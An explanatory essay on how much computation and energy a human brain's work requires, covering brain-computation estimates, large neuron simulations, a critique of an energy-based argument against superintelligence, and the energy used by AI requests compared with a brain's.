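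Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to take little computation to model. A dendrite branches like a tree, so signals from different branches meet only on their way to the cell body, and there can't be more meeting points than inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes one FLOP and each threshold takes ten. Without branches, modeling the neuron takes 1,010 FLOP per step. With ten branches, each with its own threshold, it takes 1,120. Even a threshold for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

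The argument is weaker than it looks, because it starts from a model that does arithmetic for every synapse at every step. Carlsmith's spike count allows arithmetic only when a spike arrives. Computing a hundred or a thousand thresholds per neuron every millisecond could take a hundred or a thousand times as much arithmetic as that count allows.

Researchers can't yet check which model captures what a neuron does in a living brain, because they have no way to record or control all of its inputs.

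### Scaling up from the retina

Engineers can estimate the brain's computation without deciding which details of a neuron matter if they already have a program that does the work of one part of the nervous system. They multiply the computation the program needs by how many times larger the brain is than that part.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in the 1980s with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million light-sensitive cells and sends its results to the brain along a million fibres. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. His robot vision programs needed about 100 calculations for each detection:

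10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He used this figure to predict when computers would catch up with people.

Both steps are open to question. The retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when something expected fails to appear. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith estimated, with little confidence, that neural networks trained to predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

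The size of the brain relative to the retina is also uncertain. The brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, while scaling up the estimates based on neural networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Estimates based on image recognition are much lower. In Carlsmith's example, an efficient network takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count alone gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and because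 the networks make mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith concludes only that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is probably not much too low.

### The Landauer limit as a ceiling

Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3×10⁻²¹ J (the Landauer limit), so a brain running on 20 W can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second.

In 2016, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, published a ceiling of 1.6×10²² bit erasures per second. He took the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to be 1.3×10⁻²¹ J at body temperature. This is less than half the actual value, so his ceiling is more than twice as high as it should be.

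Converting bits to FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That seems generous, since a single FLOP handles many bits, but no law of physics guarantees it. The calculation also leaves out any useful steps in the brain that erase nothing. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's functions would take more FLOP/s than this upper limit.

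The brain probably handles far fewer bits per second than its energy use would physically allow. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998, from measurements on the blowfly's eye, that nerve cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the physical minimum of energy for each bit. If the same holds for the human brain, it handles about 7×10¹³ to 7×10¹⁶ bits per second, close to the estimates from counting spikes. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* gives a figure of 2.37 W, which implies 8×10²⁰ bits per second, but this rests on a maximum estimate, so the lower range seems more plausible. Both results count bits, and a task that handles few bits can still take a lot of arithmetic. Finding the prime factors of one 800-bit number, for example, took about 900 years of processor time.

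### Counting messages

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, so supercomputer designers use a second kind of speed test, which measures how quickly a machine can follow the links in a huge random network. The result is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points. The brain also spends much of its energy on communication. If neurons are the points and synapses are the links, a brain traverses an edge whenever a spike crosses a synapse.

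AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made an estimate on this basis in *Brain performance in TEPS*. It multiplied 1.8×10¹⁴ to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer in November 2014 reached 2.3×10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of that range. In November 2025 Nvidia announced 4.1×10¹⁴ TEPS, near the top of the range, on a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips.

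The comparison assumes that following a link in the test takes as much work as passing on a spike. The largest test networks had 2×10¹² points with about 32 links each, while the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with several thousand connections each. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the time to search a network depends mainly on the total number of links.

AI Impacts presented the result as a relatively independent check on estimates of the brain's computation, but it is the product of the same two quantities that Carlsmith uses to count spikes. An error in the firing rate would therefore make both estimates wrong.

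To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. That ratio puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith, who had not checked the method in detail. It allows about 600 FLOP for every spike that reaches a synapse, a number based only on how engineers balanced arithmetic and wiring in those machines, not on any evidence about neurons.

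### Carlsmith's conclusion and a much higher estimate

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. Both estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. They are personal judgements, and he warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower numbers.

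Carlsmith found the reasons for an estimate below 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s stronger than the reasons for one above it. The brain is noisy and redundant, so a program might not have to copy every neuron. The brain may also be inefficient, because its cells must grow, repair themselves and fit in a skull, and because evolution could only modify earlier brains.

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's best guess. He argued that computers were unlikely to exceed this figure by enough this century to allow runaway growth in machine intelligence. He modelled each neuron as a small neural network of the kind used to recognise images, with the dendrites as one of its layers. Most of his total comes from the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which have about 100,000 synapses each. He considered the figure a lower bound because he left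 out the computing that proteins and genes may do inside the cell, about which too little is known. Paul Thagard, a philosopher, had reached the same order of magnitude in 2002 by counting interactions between proteins.

Critics objected first to the arithmetic. Dettmers multiplied the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of dendritic branches, as if every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. For a Purkinje cell with 10,000 branches, that gives a billion combinations. But each synapse sits on only one branch, so a program can add up the inputs to each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 110,000 steps. Dettmers also allowed 25 operations for combinations of recent moments, but a program could update a running record instead. One critic calculated that these changes, together with skipping silent synapses, would cut the total by a factor of about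 50,000. That would bring it to roughly 2×10¹⁶, within Carlsmith's range, although the critic offered this as an objection, not a new estimate.

A more basic objection is that even a correct count of the brain's computation would give only an upper bound on what its tasks require. Showing that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can't be enough would mean proving that no method could do those tasks at that rate, and a description of the brain's method doesn't prove this. Programmers often find ways to get the same result with less computation, and the filtering operation in Dettmers's model, for example, has a well-known faster form.

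Dettmers replied that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to optimise an organ that needs a lot of energy, so it is naive to expect engineers to do the same work with far fewer resources. This is a reasonable argument that the brain uses energy well. It is weaker evidence about FLOP/s, because evolution did not select for using fewer of them. A cell can carry out a complicated chemical reaction with almost no energy, while a computer would need a great deal of computation to simulate it, and the task may not require that simulation.

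Carlsmith argues that what happens inside a cell, including what its proteins do, matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. A program that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest, however intricate. But nobody can yet say which details affect the signals.

### Comparison with a current chip

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimates with Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's B300, the chip in Meta's Aiken data centre, does about 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, five times Carlsmith's best guess for a whole brain. Matching the low end of his range would take a five-hundredth of a B300, and matching the high end would take 20 B300s.

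Even Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s is now within reach. It would take 200,000 B300s, and OpenAI's site at Abilene has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, together rated at about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. But real programs run well below the rated speed, and Dettmers preferred to judge computers by a test that depends on moving data. On such a test, LineShine reaches 2.2×10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, about 50,000 times less than his estimate.

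Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic for any program that copies the brain's wiring. At one byte per synapse, the synapse strengths alone need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so storing them would take roughly 350 to 3,500 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. A program that did the same tasks in another way might need far less memory, but we can't work out how much less from the brain's wiring.

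If Carlsmith is roughly right, an organisation that can afford a few thousand chips can get enough FLOP/s for a functional match. That doesn't mean anyone has the software or knows how to make it. Training a neural network also takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

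The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how far software can lag behind hardware. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. At the Hodgkin–Huxley rate of 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating its nervous system takes less than 4×10⁸ FLOP/s, which any phone can supply. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do.

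The condition about software also makes the estimate hard to refute. If every program on a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chip falls short of a person at some task, the reason may be that no one has written the right program yet. But if a program does the task as well as a person using a tenth of the chip's computing power, that shows 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough for that task.

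## What supercomputer simulations of neurons cost, and what the cost shows

In 2012 an IBM team simulated 530 billion model neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. The supercomputer drew 7.9 MW and needed 1,542 seconds to compute one second of activity. Some people conclude from such results that a thinking machine must be close, since computers can already simulate enough neurons, while others conclude from the electricity use that one is out of reach.

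Both conclusions depend on treating a neuron simulation as a functional match. A neuron simulation is a program that computes how the states of model neurons change, at a chosen level of detail. A functional match needn't contain any neurons, and a program can simulate billions of neurons correctly without doing any task.

### Point neurons and branching neurons

The models that need the least computation treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage, which the program usually updates every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond. Each update takes little arithmetic, but delivering the spikes is harder because each one goes to thousands of other neurons, many on other processors. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) identify this traffic as the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons.

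A detailed model represents the neuron's shape by dividing the cell and its branches into hundreds of short pieces, called compartments, each with its own voltage. At every time step, the program calculates how much current flows through the ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane, and into neighbouring compartments. By Carlsmith's figures, this takes very roughly a billion times as much arithmetic as a simple two-equation model.

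The slowdown is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. Neuroscientists also call it the real-time factor. *Constructive community race* (2025) uses this term in reviewing work on a benchmark model of the roughly 77,000 neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Several machines now run that model faster than real time, but much larger networks still run slower than the brain.

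Multiplying a machine's power by the slowdown gives the energy it uses per simulated second. The same number is the power a real-time version would need if the program's speed rose in proportion to the number of processors. Because the processors have to exchange spikes, the speed-up is usually smaller, so real-time figures calculated this way tend to be too low for the same hardware and program.

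| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Machine | Slowdown | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6×10⁹ | 8.9×10¹² | Points | Dawn | 83 to 1,000 | 1.1 MW |
| IBM, 2012 | 5.3×10¹¹ | 1.4×10¹⁴ | Points | Sequoia | 1,542 | 7.9 MW |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7×10⁹ | 1.0×10¹³ | Points | K, 82,944 processors | 2,400 | 12.7 MW |
| K computer, later run | 6.0×10⁹ | 2.5×10¹³ | Points | K, 63,504 nodes | 322 | about 9 MW |
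| Blue Brain, as reported in 2023 | 10⁷ | – | Branches and ion channels | Blue Brain's supercomputer | 29,000 | 0.27 MW |
| Random network, 2025 | 2.3×10⁸ | 2.6×10¹² | Points | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | – | about 0.6 MW |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9×10⁶ | 2.6×10¹⁰ | Branches and ion channels | Fugaku | 32 | about 30 MW |
| Human-cortex-sized network | 2×10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | Points | JUPITER | projected | 15.8 MW |

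A dash marks a missing figure. Except for Blue Brain, each power figure is what the machine draws on the TOP500 test, reduced in proportion if the run used only part of the machine.

### The simulated cat

IBM's team, led by Dharmendra Modha, began in December 2006 with a network of 8 million neurons, 40% of the size of a mouse's cortex, followed in April 2007 by one of 56 million, the size of a rat's (Modha 2009, *Archives for 2009*). Both ran ten times slower than real time. The network of November 2009 had 1.617 billion point neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues 2009, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*). It filled the 144 terabytes of memory in Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, using about 16 bytes per synapse. IBM called it cat-scale because it had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex.

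Accounts of the simulation's speed differ. Modha says in one place that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in another that it ran 83 times slower. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues give a slowdown of 643 times for each spike per second that the average neuron fires, so a more active network takes longer to simulate. By that rule, a slowdown of 83 times would mean that the average neuron fired about once every eight seconds. Berkeley Lab, where one of the co-authors worked, nevertheless described the run as near real-time.

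Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the paper a hoax. Blue Brain modelled neurons in detail, and its best-known paper, published in *Cell* in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons of a rat's cortex. Markram complained that IBM's point neurons were "missing 99.999% of the brain" (Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009). He added that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points, and that his own project could too but wouldn't call the result a cat's brain (eWeek, *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*).

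Modha had counted neurons and synapses, while Markram cared about what happens inside each one. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* noted that the activity in both teams' simulations looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour. The simulations had no senses, muscles or spinal cord, and no cerebellum, which organises movement. According to the article, neither side could win the argument yet, because a simple model may leave out something essential, while a detailed one needs an almost endless list of measurements, many of which nobody has made.

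Modha had acknowledged this, writing that the simulated cat "does not chase the rat" and that neuroscientists did not know how to wire up a cognitive system. The network did reproduce some features of real brains. A stimulus spread through its layers in a pattern similar to those recorded in animals, and its activity alternated between busy and quiet periods, as in sleep. In one demonstration the team fed in the IBM logo and filmed the response travelling through the simulated cortex, but the network wasn't learning to recognise the logo.

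Both men made predictions for 2019. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recalls that Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years in a 2009 lecture. Modha was more cautious, saying that a near-real-time simulation at human scale might become possible on a computer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 4 petabytes of memory. His figures roughly follow from the cat run, which covered 4.5% of a human cortex on 5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

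- Memory: 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3.2 petabytes
- Speed: 5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 9×10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A slowdown of 643 instead of 83 would raise the required speed to 7×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about three times that of LineShine, the fastest machine on the 2026 TOP500 list. Exascale computers arrived in 2022, three years after the date Modha gave, but nobody has produced the simulated human brain that Markram promised.

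### Networks as large as a human brain

IBM had already simulated more neurons than the human brain has in 2012. The machines used by the team grew from 4,096 processor cores in February 2007 to 1,572,864 for the run on Sequoia, also at Lawrence Livermore (Modha 2012). The team designed the simulated neurons to suit a planned low-power chip. Each had only about 260 synapses, while a neuron in the human cortex has thousands, and nobody at IBM claimed to have simulated a human brain.

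In 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a larger run on the same computer, with 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, that took 322 seconds per simulated second. At the machine's usual power, the 2013 run used about 30 billion joules per simulated second and the larger one about 3 billion. The energy used per neuron therefore fell to less than a thirtieth on the same hardware. Some of this saving may be due to differences between the networks rather than better software, but a single run doesn't establish how much energy it takes to simulate a point neuron.

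The Digital Brain, a platform from Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, as Wenlian Lu and colleagues reported in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. The simulation had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. Golosio and colleagues point out that the platform does not store information about individual synapses, which saves a lot of memory but makes it harder to study how particular connections behave.

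The largest simulation in the paper by Golosio and colleagues had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. In the newest claim of human scale, Futurism reported that a team had run a network with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cerebral cortex on JUPITER, the exascale machine at Jülich in Germany. The paper contains no such run, and its largest network had about 1% as many neurons.

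To estimate the memory and construction time that larger networks would need, the team used what it calls a dry run. Four processes each built their share of a much larger network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. This showed how much memory each processor would need and how long construction would take, but it did not simulate any neurons firing. From these results the team calculated that a network of 2×10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses could run on JUPITER, which the paper describes as upcoming.

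The estimate is good evidence that the network would fit in memory, but weaker evidence about its speed. Even a successful run would not reproduce the cortex. Every neuron in the test network can connect to any other at random, whereas most connections in a real cortex are to nearby cells. The number of synapses is also low. Golosio and colleagues describe 3.5×10¹³ connections as about 10% of those in the human cortex, so 10¹⁴ would be nearer 30%. Thomas Nowotny, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, cautioned in Futurism's report that simulating a network as large as a brain is not the same as simulating the brain.

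The same team also simulated a smaller network with more realistic wiring, using 4.13 million neurons to represent 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex. On 32 older graphics processors, it ran 15 times slower than real time. Its activity resembles that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

### A mouse cortex in detail

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. According to the institute's announcement (Dueweke, 2025), it had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments. The simulation took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

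Fugaku draws about 30 MW, so 32 seconds of computing uses about 10⁹ joules. At Herculano-Houzel's average of 3×10⁻¹⁰ W per neuron, a mouse brain of 70 million neurons uses about 0.02 W. The simulation therefore used nearly 50 billion times as much energy as the mouse's whole brain uses in one second, although it covered only the cortex.

Even this model is a simplification. Neulite's *Publication*, a page about the software, says that it uses "perisomatic" neurons, in which the ion channels that respond to voltage sit at the cell body and the branches, or dendrites, conduct signals passively. The model therefore leaves out the spikes that real dendrites can produce, which account for much of the dispute over how complex a neuron is. Its connections are fixed, so it doesn't learn. It also leaves out the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. The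 researchers simulated a resting brain with only a rough version of sensory input.

Arkhipov thinks a whole monkey brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but he told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. Biologists would have to collect much more data to make the model realistic.

None of the networks in the table can recognise a face, move a limb or answer a question, but not for lack of neurons. Spaun, a network of 2.5 million point neurons that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in *Science* in 2012, recognises handwritten digits, remembers lists of them and writes its answers with a simulated arm. IBM's network of the same year had about 200,000 times as many neurons. Spaun's designers chose the connections so that each part would do a particular job, while the larger networks mostly had random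 or statistical wiring. Spaun is far from a general intelligence, but it suggests that behaviour depends more on how neurons are connected than on how many there are.

### Stiefel and Coggan's energy equation

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, neuroscientists at the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, used the cost of a detailed simulation to argue that energy rules out artificial superintelligence. By this they mean a machine significantly more intelligent than people, built from present-day semiconductors. Their equation multiplies four quantities:

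E = E_brain × f × G × s

E is the power the machine would need, and E_brain is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 W. The factor f is how many times less efficient a computer is than a brain. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed, and s is the required margin, which they set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

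Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in the preprint *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, arrived at:

12 W × 2.7×10¹⁴ × 8×10⁶ × 3 = 7.8×10²² W

That is about a five-thousandth of the Sun's output and 450,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The group of 8 million comes from assuming that 1% of people plan and coordinate humanity's affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing so.

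The published version, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, has a softer title, but its power estimate is a hundred times higher, at 7.8×10²⁴ W, or about a fiftieth of the Sun's output. It counts all 8 billion people, which raises the result a thousandfold, and uses an f of 2.7×10¹³, which lowers it tenfold. The paper compares its equation to the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and invites readers to put in revised values.

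### Recomputing the result

The value of f comes from a Blue Brain simulation of 10 million neurons, which used 270 kW and took more than eight hours to compute one second of activity. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, a slowdown of about 2.9×10⁴. The preprint uses 3×10⁵ in its calculation, though its text describes the simulation as "thirty thousand times slower". The published version corrects the figure to 3×10⁴.

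A second error remains in both versions. Before correcting for the slowdown, the authors scale 270 kW up from 10 million neurons to a human brain's 10¹¹ and get 2.7 billion watts. Dividing by 12 W gives a ratio of 2.3×10⁸, but they use 9×10⁸, which is four times too high.

Starting again from their inputs:

- Energy for one simulated second: 270,000 W × 28,800 s = 7.8×10⁹ J
- Power to run the 10 million neurons in real time: 7.8×10⁹ W
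- Power for 10¹¹ neurons: 7.8×10⁹ W × 10⁴ = 7.8×10¹³ W

So simulating a human brain in this way would take about 8×10¹³ W, four times the world's energy use. The published paper gives the same figure, 7.7×10¹³ joules for "1 second of thought", but its equation implies 3.2×10¹⁴ W for a single brain. Correcting the error hardly affects the argument, because nobody could supply either amount.

The result changes far more if the machine only has to do what a brain does. Carlsmith's best guess for that was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a fifth of what an Nvidia B300 does with 8-bit numbers. The chip and its share of the server use 2.2 kilowatts, and a fifth of that is 440 W. Programs can run well below the chip's rated speed, so a kilowatt is a reasonable round number, nearly 80 billion times less than 8×10¹³ W.

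Most of this gap comes from the level of detail. The Blue Brain run used 1.46×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scaling that to 10¹¹ neurons in real time gives 4×10²³ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's very rough 10²⁴ for simulating a brain with all its neurons' branches. The scaled figure is 400 million times his best guess for matching the brain's function. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from the energy per operation, which was about 2×10⁻¹⁰ joules in the Blue Brain run and is about 10⁻¹² joules in the estimate for a current chip. The energy fell mainly because newer chips are more efficient and 8-bit numbers need less work.

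The simulations themselves show how much the model matters. Each figure below is the power for 10¹¹ neurons in real time, scaled up in the same way:

| Basis of the estimate | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| IBM, 2012: very simple points with few synapses | 2×10⁹ |
| K computer, later run: points | 5×10¹⁰ |
| K computer, 2013: points | 2×10¹² |
| Fugaku: passive branches, ion channels at the cell body | 10¹³ |
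| Blue Brain: branches and ion channels | 8×10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on current chips: no particular model of neurons | 10³ |

Software and hardware explain part of the spread, as the two K computer runs show. But every row except the last gives the power used by one way of simulating neurons, and these figures already differ by a factor of more than 30,000. None of them can be a lower bound on the power that intelligence requires. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls its efficiency estimate a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells. Including them would take more power, but this bears on the power needed to copy a brain, which may be much higher than the power needed to do its work.

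The last row is uncertain too. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the machine would need about 100 kilowatts. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would need about a gigawatt, roughly the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre.

### The size of the group

If we replace the first two terms of the equation with a kilowatt per brain, the preprint's 8 million people and a margin of 3 give a total of 24 GW, about 5% of US electricity generation. With the same margin, the published version's 8 billion people would need 2.4×10¹³ W, slightly more than all the energy the world uses. Someone who insists on the larger group could still argue that the machine is infeasible for now.

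But the larger group is hard to justify as a comparison. Most of the world's brain power goes into running separate lives, and much of the thinking repeats what someone else has done. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* itself says that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. A machine could be significantly more intelligent than any person without outthinking everyone combined.

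The margin of 3 is also a problem because it comes from comparing one human with one chimpanzee. Nobody thinks a person needs three times the combined brain tissue of all chimpanzees to be more intelligent than them. If the analogy holds, it implies a machine with three times the computation of one human brain, which would need 3 kilowatts at a kilowatt per brain.

### Whether there is a shortcut

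Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, but argue that it has to carry out the same amount of computation as the brain. They reject "shortcuts" through clever programming because they think clever algorithms are neither robust nor flexible enough to be truly intelligent. They add that even if leaving out the biological detail made a machine a thousand times more efficient, it would still need far too much energy.

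They measure "the same amount of computation" by the work a digital computer does to calculate the currents in a cell. This measure is weak because the cell itself doesn't do that arithmetic.

Simulating a pocket calculator's chip can take far more computation than doing the same arithmetic directly. Suppose the chip has 5,000 transistors, and a program simulates it by recalculating the current in every transistor 100 million times per simulated second, using 1,000 FLOP each time. The simulation then takes 5×10¹⁴ FLOP per simulated second. If the calculator needs a hundredth of a second to add two numbers, simulating that addition takes 5×10¹² FLOP, while an ordinary processor can add the numbers with one.

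A supercomputer as efficient as Blue Brain's can add the two numbers directly using about 2×10⁻¹⁰ joules, thousands of times less than the millionth of a joule used by a calculator that runs on a ten-thousandth of a watt. The simulated sum would use about 900 joules on the same hardware. Stiefel and Coggan's method would therefore wrongly imply that the calculator is about a billion times as efficient as the supercomputer, and that any computer would use too much energy to replace it.

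The example shows that doing a device's job can take less computation than simulating the device in detail. Thinking may not have a similar shortcut. Engineers know the rules of addition and can write them into a program, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for thinking. If the brain's abilities depended on the detailed behaviour of every channel and protein, a machine might have to reproduce much of that behaviour.

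AI systems are more direct evidence, because they already do difficult intellectual work without simulating biological neurons. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

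Such systems run on accelerator chips in data centres. The largest site can supply about 10⁹ W to its computers, about 1/75,000 of the 8×10¹³ W that Stiefel and Coggan's inputs imply for a detailed simulation of one brain. Even a problem that occupied the whole site would use far less power than that simulation, and in practice a site handles many requests at once.

Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these are still limited domains. In their paper, they don't accept maze navigation or written text as evidence of human-level intelligence, and they require the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. They wrote in 2023 that even building a footpath, which involves spatial planning and a mix of tools and materials, takes more computation than any AI system could manage. Success at mathematics and programming doesn't settle whether a machine can build a footpath or do everything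 else a person can.

But a software task that takes a person two days requires planning, finding mistakes and changing course, so it is harder to dismiss than a maze. To rule out the rest on energy grounds, someone would have to identify an ability that a machine can't have without computing at the level of ion channels. Stiefel and Coggan assume that general intelligence is one, but they don't describe a task that would test this.

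## Energy use of brains and computers doing similar work

A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as fifty million human brains, but it can serve millions of people at once. A gigawatt shared among a billion users is one watt each, a twentieth of what a user's brain draws.

A gigawatt shared equally among a billion people gives each person 24 watt-hours (Wh) a day, according to *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates (Bahi, 2026). One watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Bahi estimates that a short chatbot answer takes about 0.34 Wh, so each person's share would cover about 70 answers a day. A programming task given to an AI agent, a program that works through many steps on its own, takes about 150 Wh, so a day's share would cover only about a sixth of one task.

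To compare the efficiency of a person and a machine, we have to measure the total energy each uses to do the same task, because they take different times to finish.

### The energy of one request

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. That is 864 joules, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. The researchers metered the machines that serve Gemini and added the idle machines Google keeps in reserve, as well as cooling and other losses in the building. They left out training, outside networks and the user's device.

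Whether a person uses less energy than a computer therefore depends on how long the person takes. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed estimate that a language model uses 0.31 Wh to produce an answer of 300 tokens (word fragments), or about 225 words. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs five or six minutes to write that much, and their brain uses 1.9 Wh in that time, six times as much as the machine.

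The brain uses less energy than a computer for very short answers. A person can name the capital of France in about two seconds, using about 40 joules of brain energy. Bahi lists 0.053 Wh, or 190 joules, for generating ten tokens.

The table converts several estimates of machine energy use into the time a person could work on the same energy. A person who finishes the task in less than that time uses less energy than the machine.

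| Task | Energy used by AI | Brain alone (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Programming task for an agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Design of an ammonia plant | 6,000 to 116,000 Wh | 300 to 5,800 hours | 60 to 1,160 hours |

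The last row comes from *ChemE-as-Code*, in which AI agents designed a chemical plant. The range is wide because the provider publishes no energy data, and because agents repeatedly reread stored text and nobody outside the company knows how much energy that uses. Five engineers would work about 1,700 hours in two months, which is within the range for the brain alone and above the range for the whole body. The highest estimate equals the electricity the finished plant would use in 11 seconds.

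The figures for longer tasks are less certain. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's value for a reasoning answer come from one modelling study, and the range is 1.1 to 34 Wh. The 150 Wh for a programming task is an average over tasks of different lengths, so it may correspond to an hour of a programmer's work or to several days.

A fair comparison also needs results of equal quality. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts, each success takes 300 Wh, as much energy as a brain uses in 15 hours. Someone usually also has to write the request and check the result. Half an hour of checking uses 10 Wh of brain energy, which is much less than the agent uses but thirty times the energy of a short chatbot answer.

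Handing work to a machine saves very little of the brain's energy. Hard thinking raises the brain's power by only a few per cent, so the brain of a person who stops doing a task still uses nearly 20 W. The comparison measures efficiency, not total energy use, because the machine's electricity is added to what the person uses anyway.

### What to include

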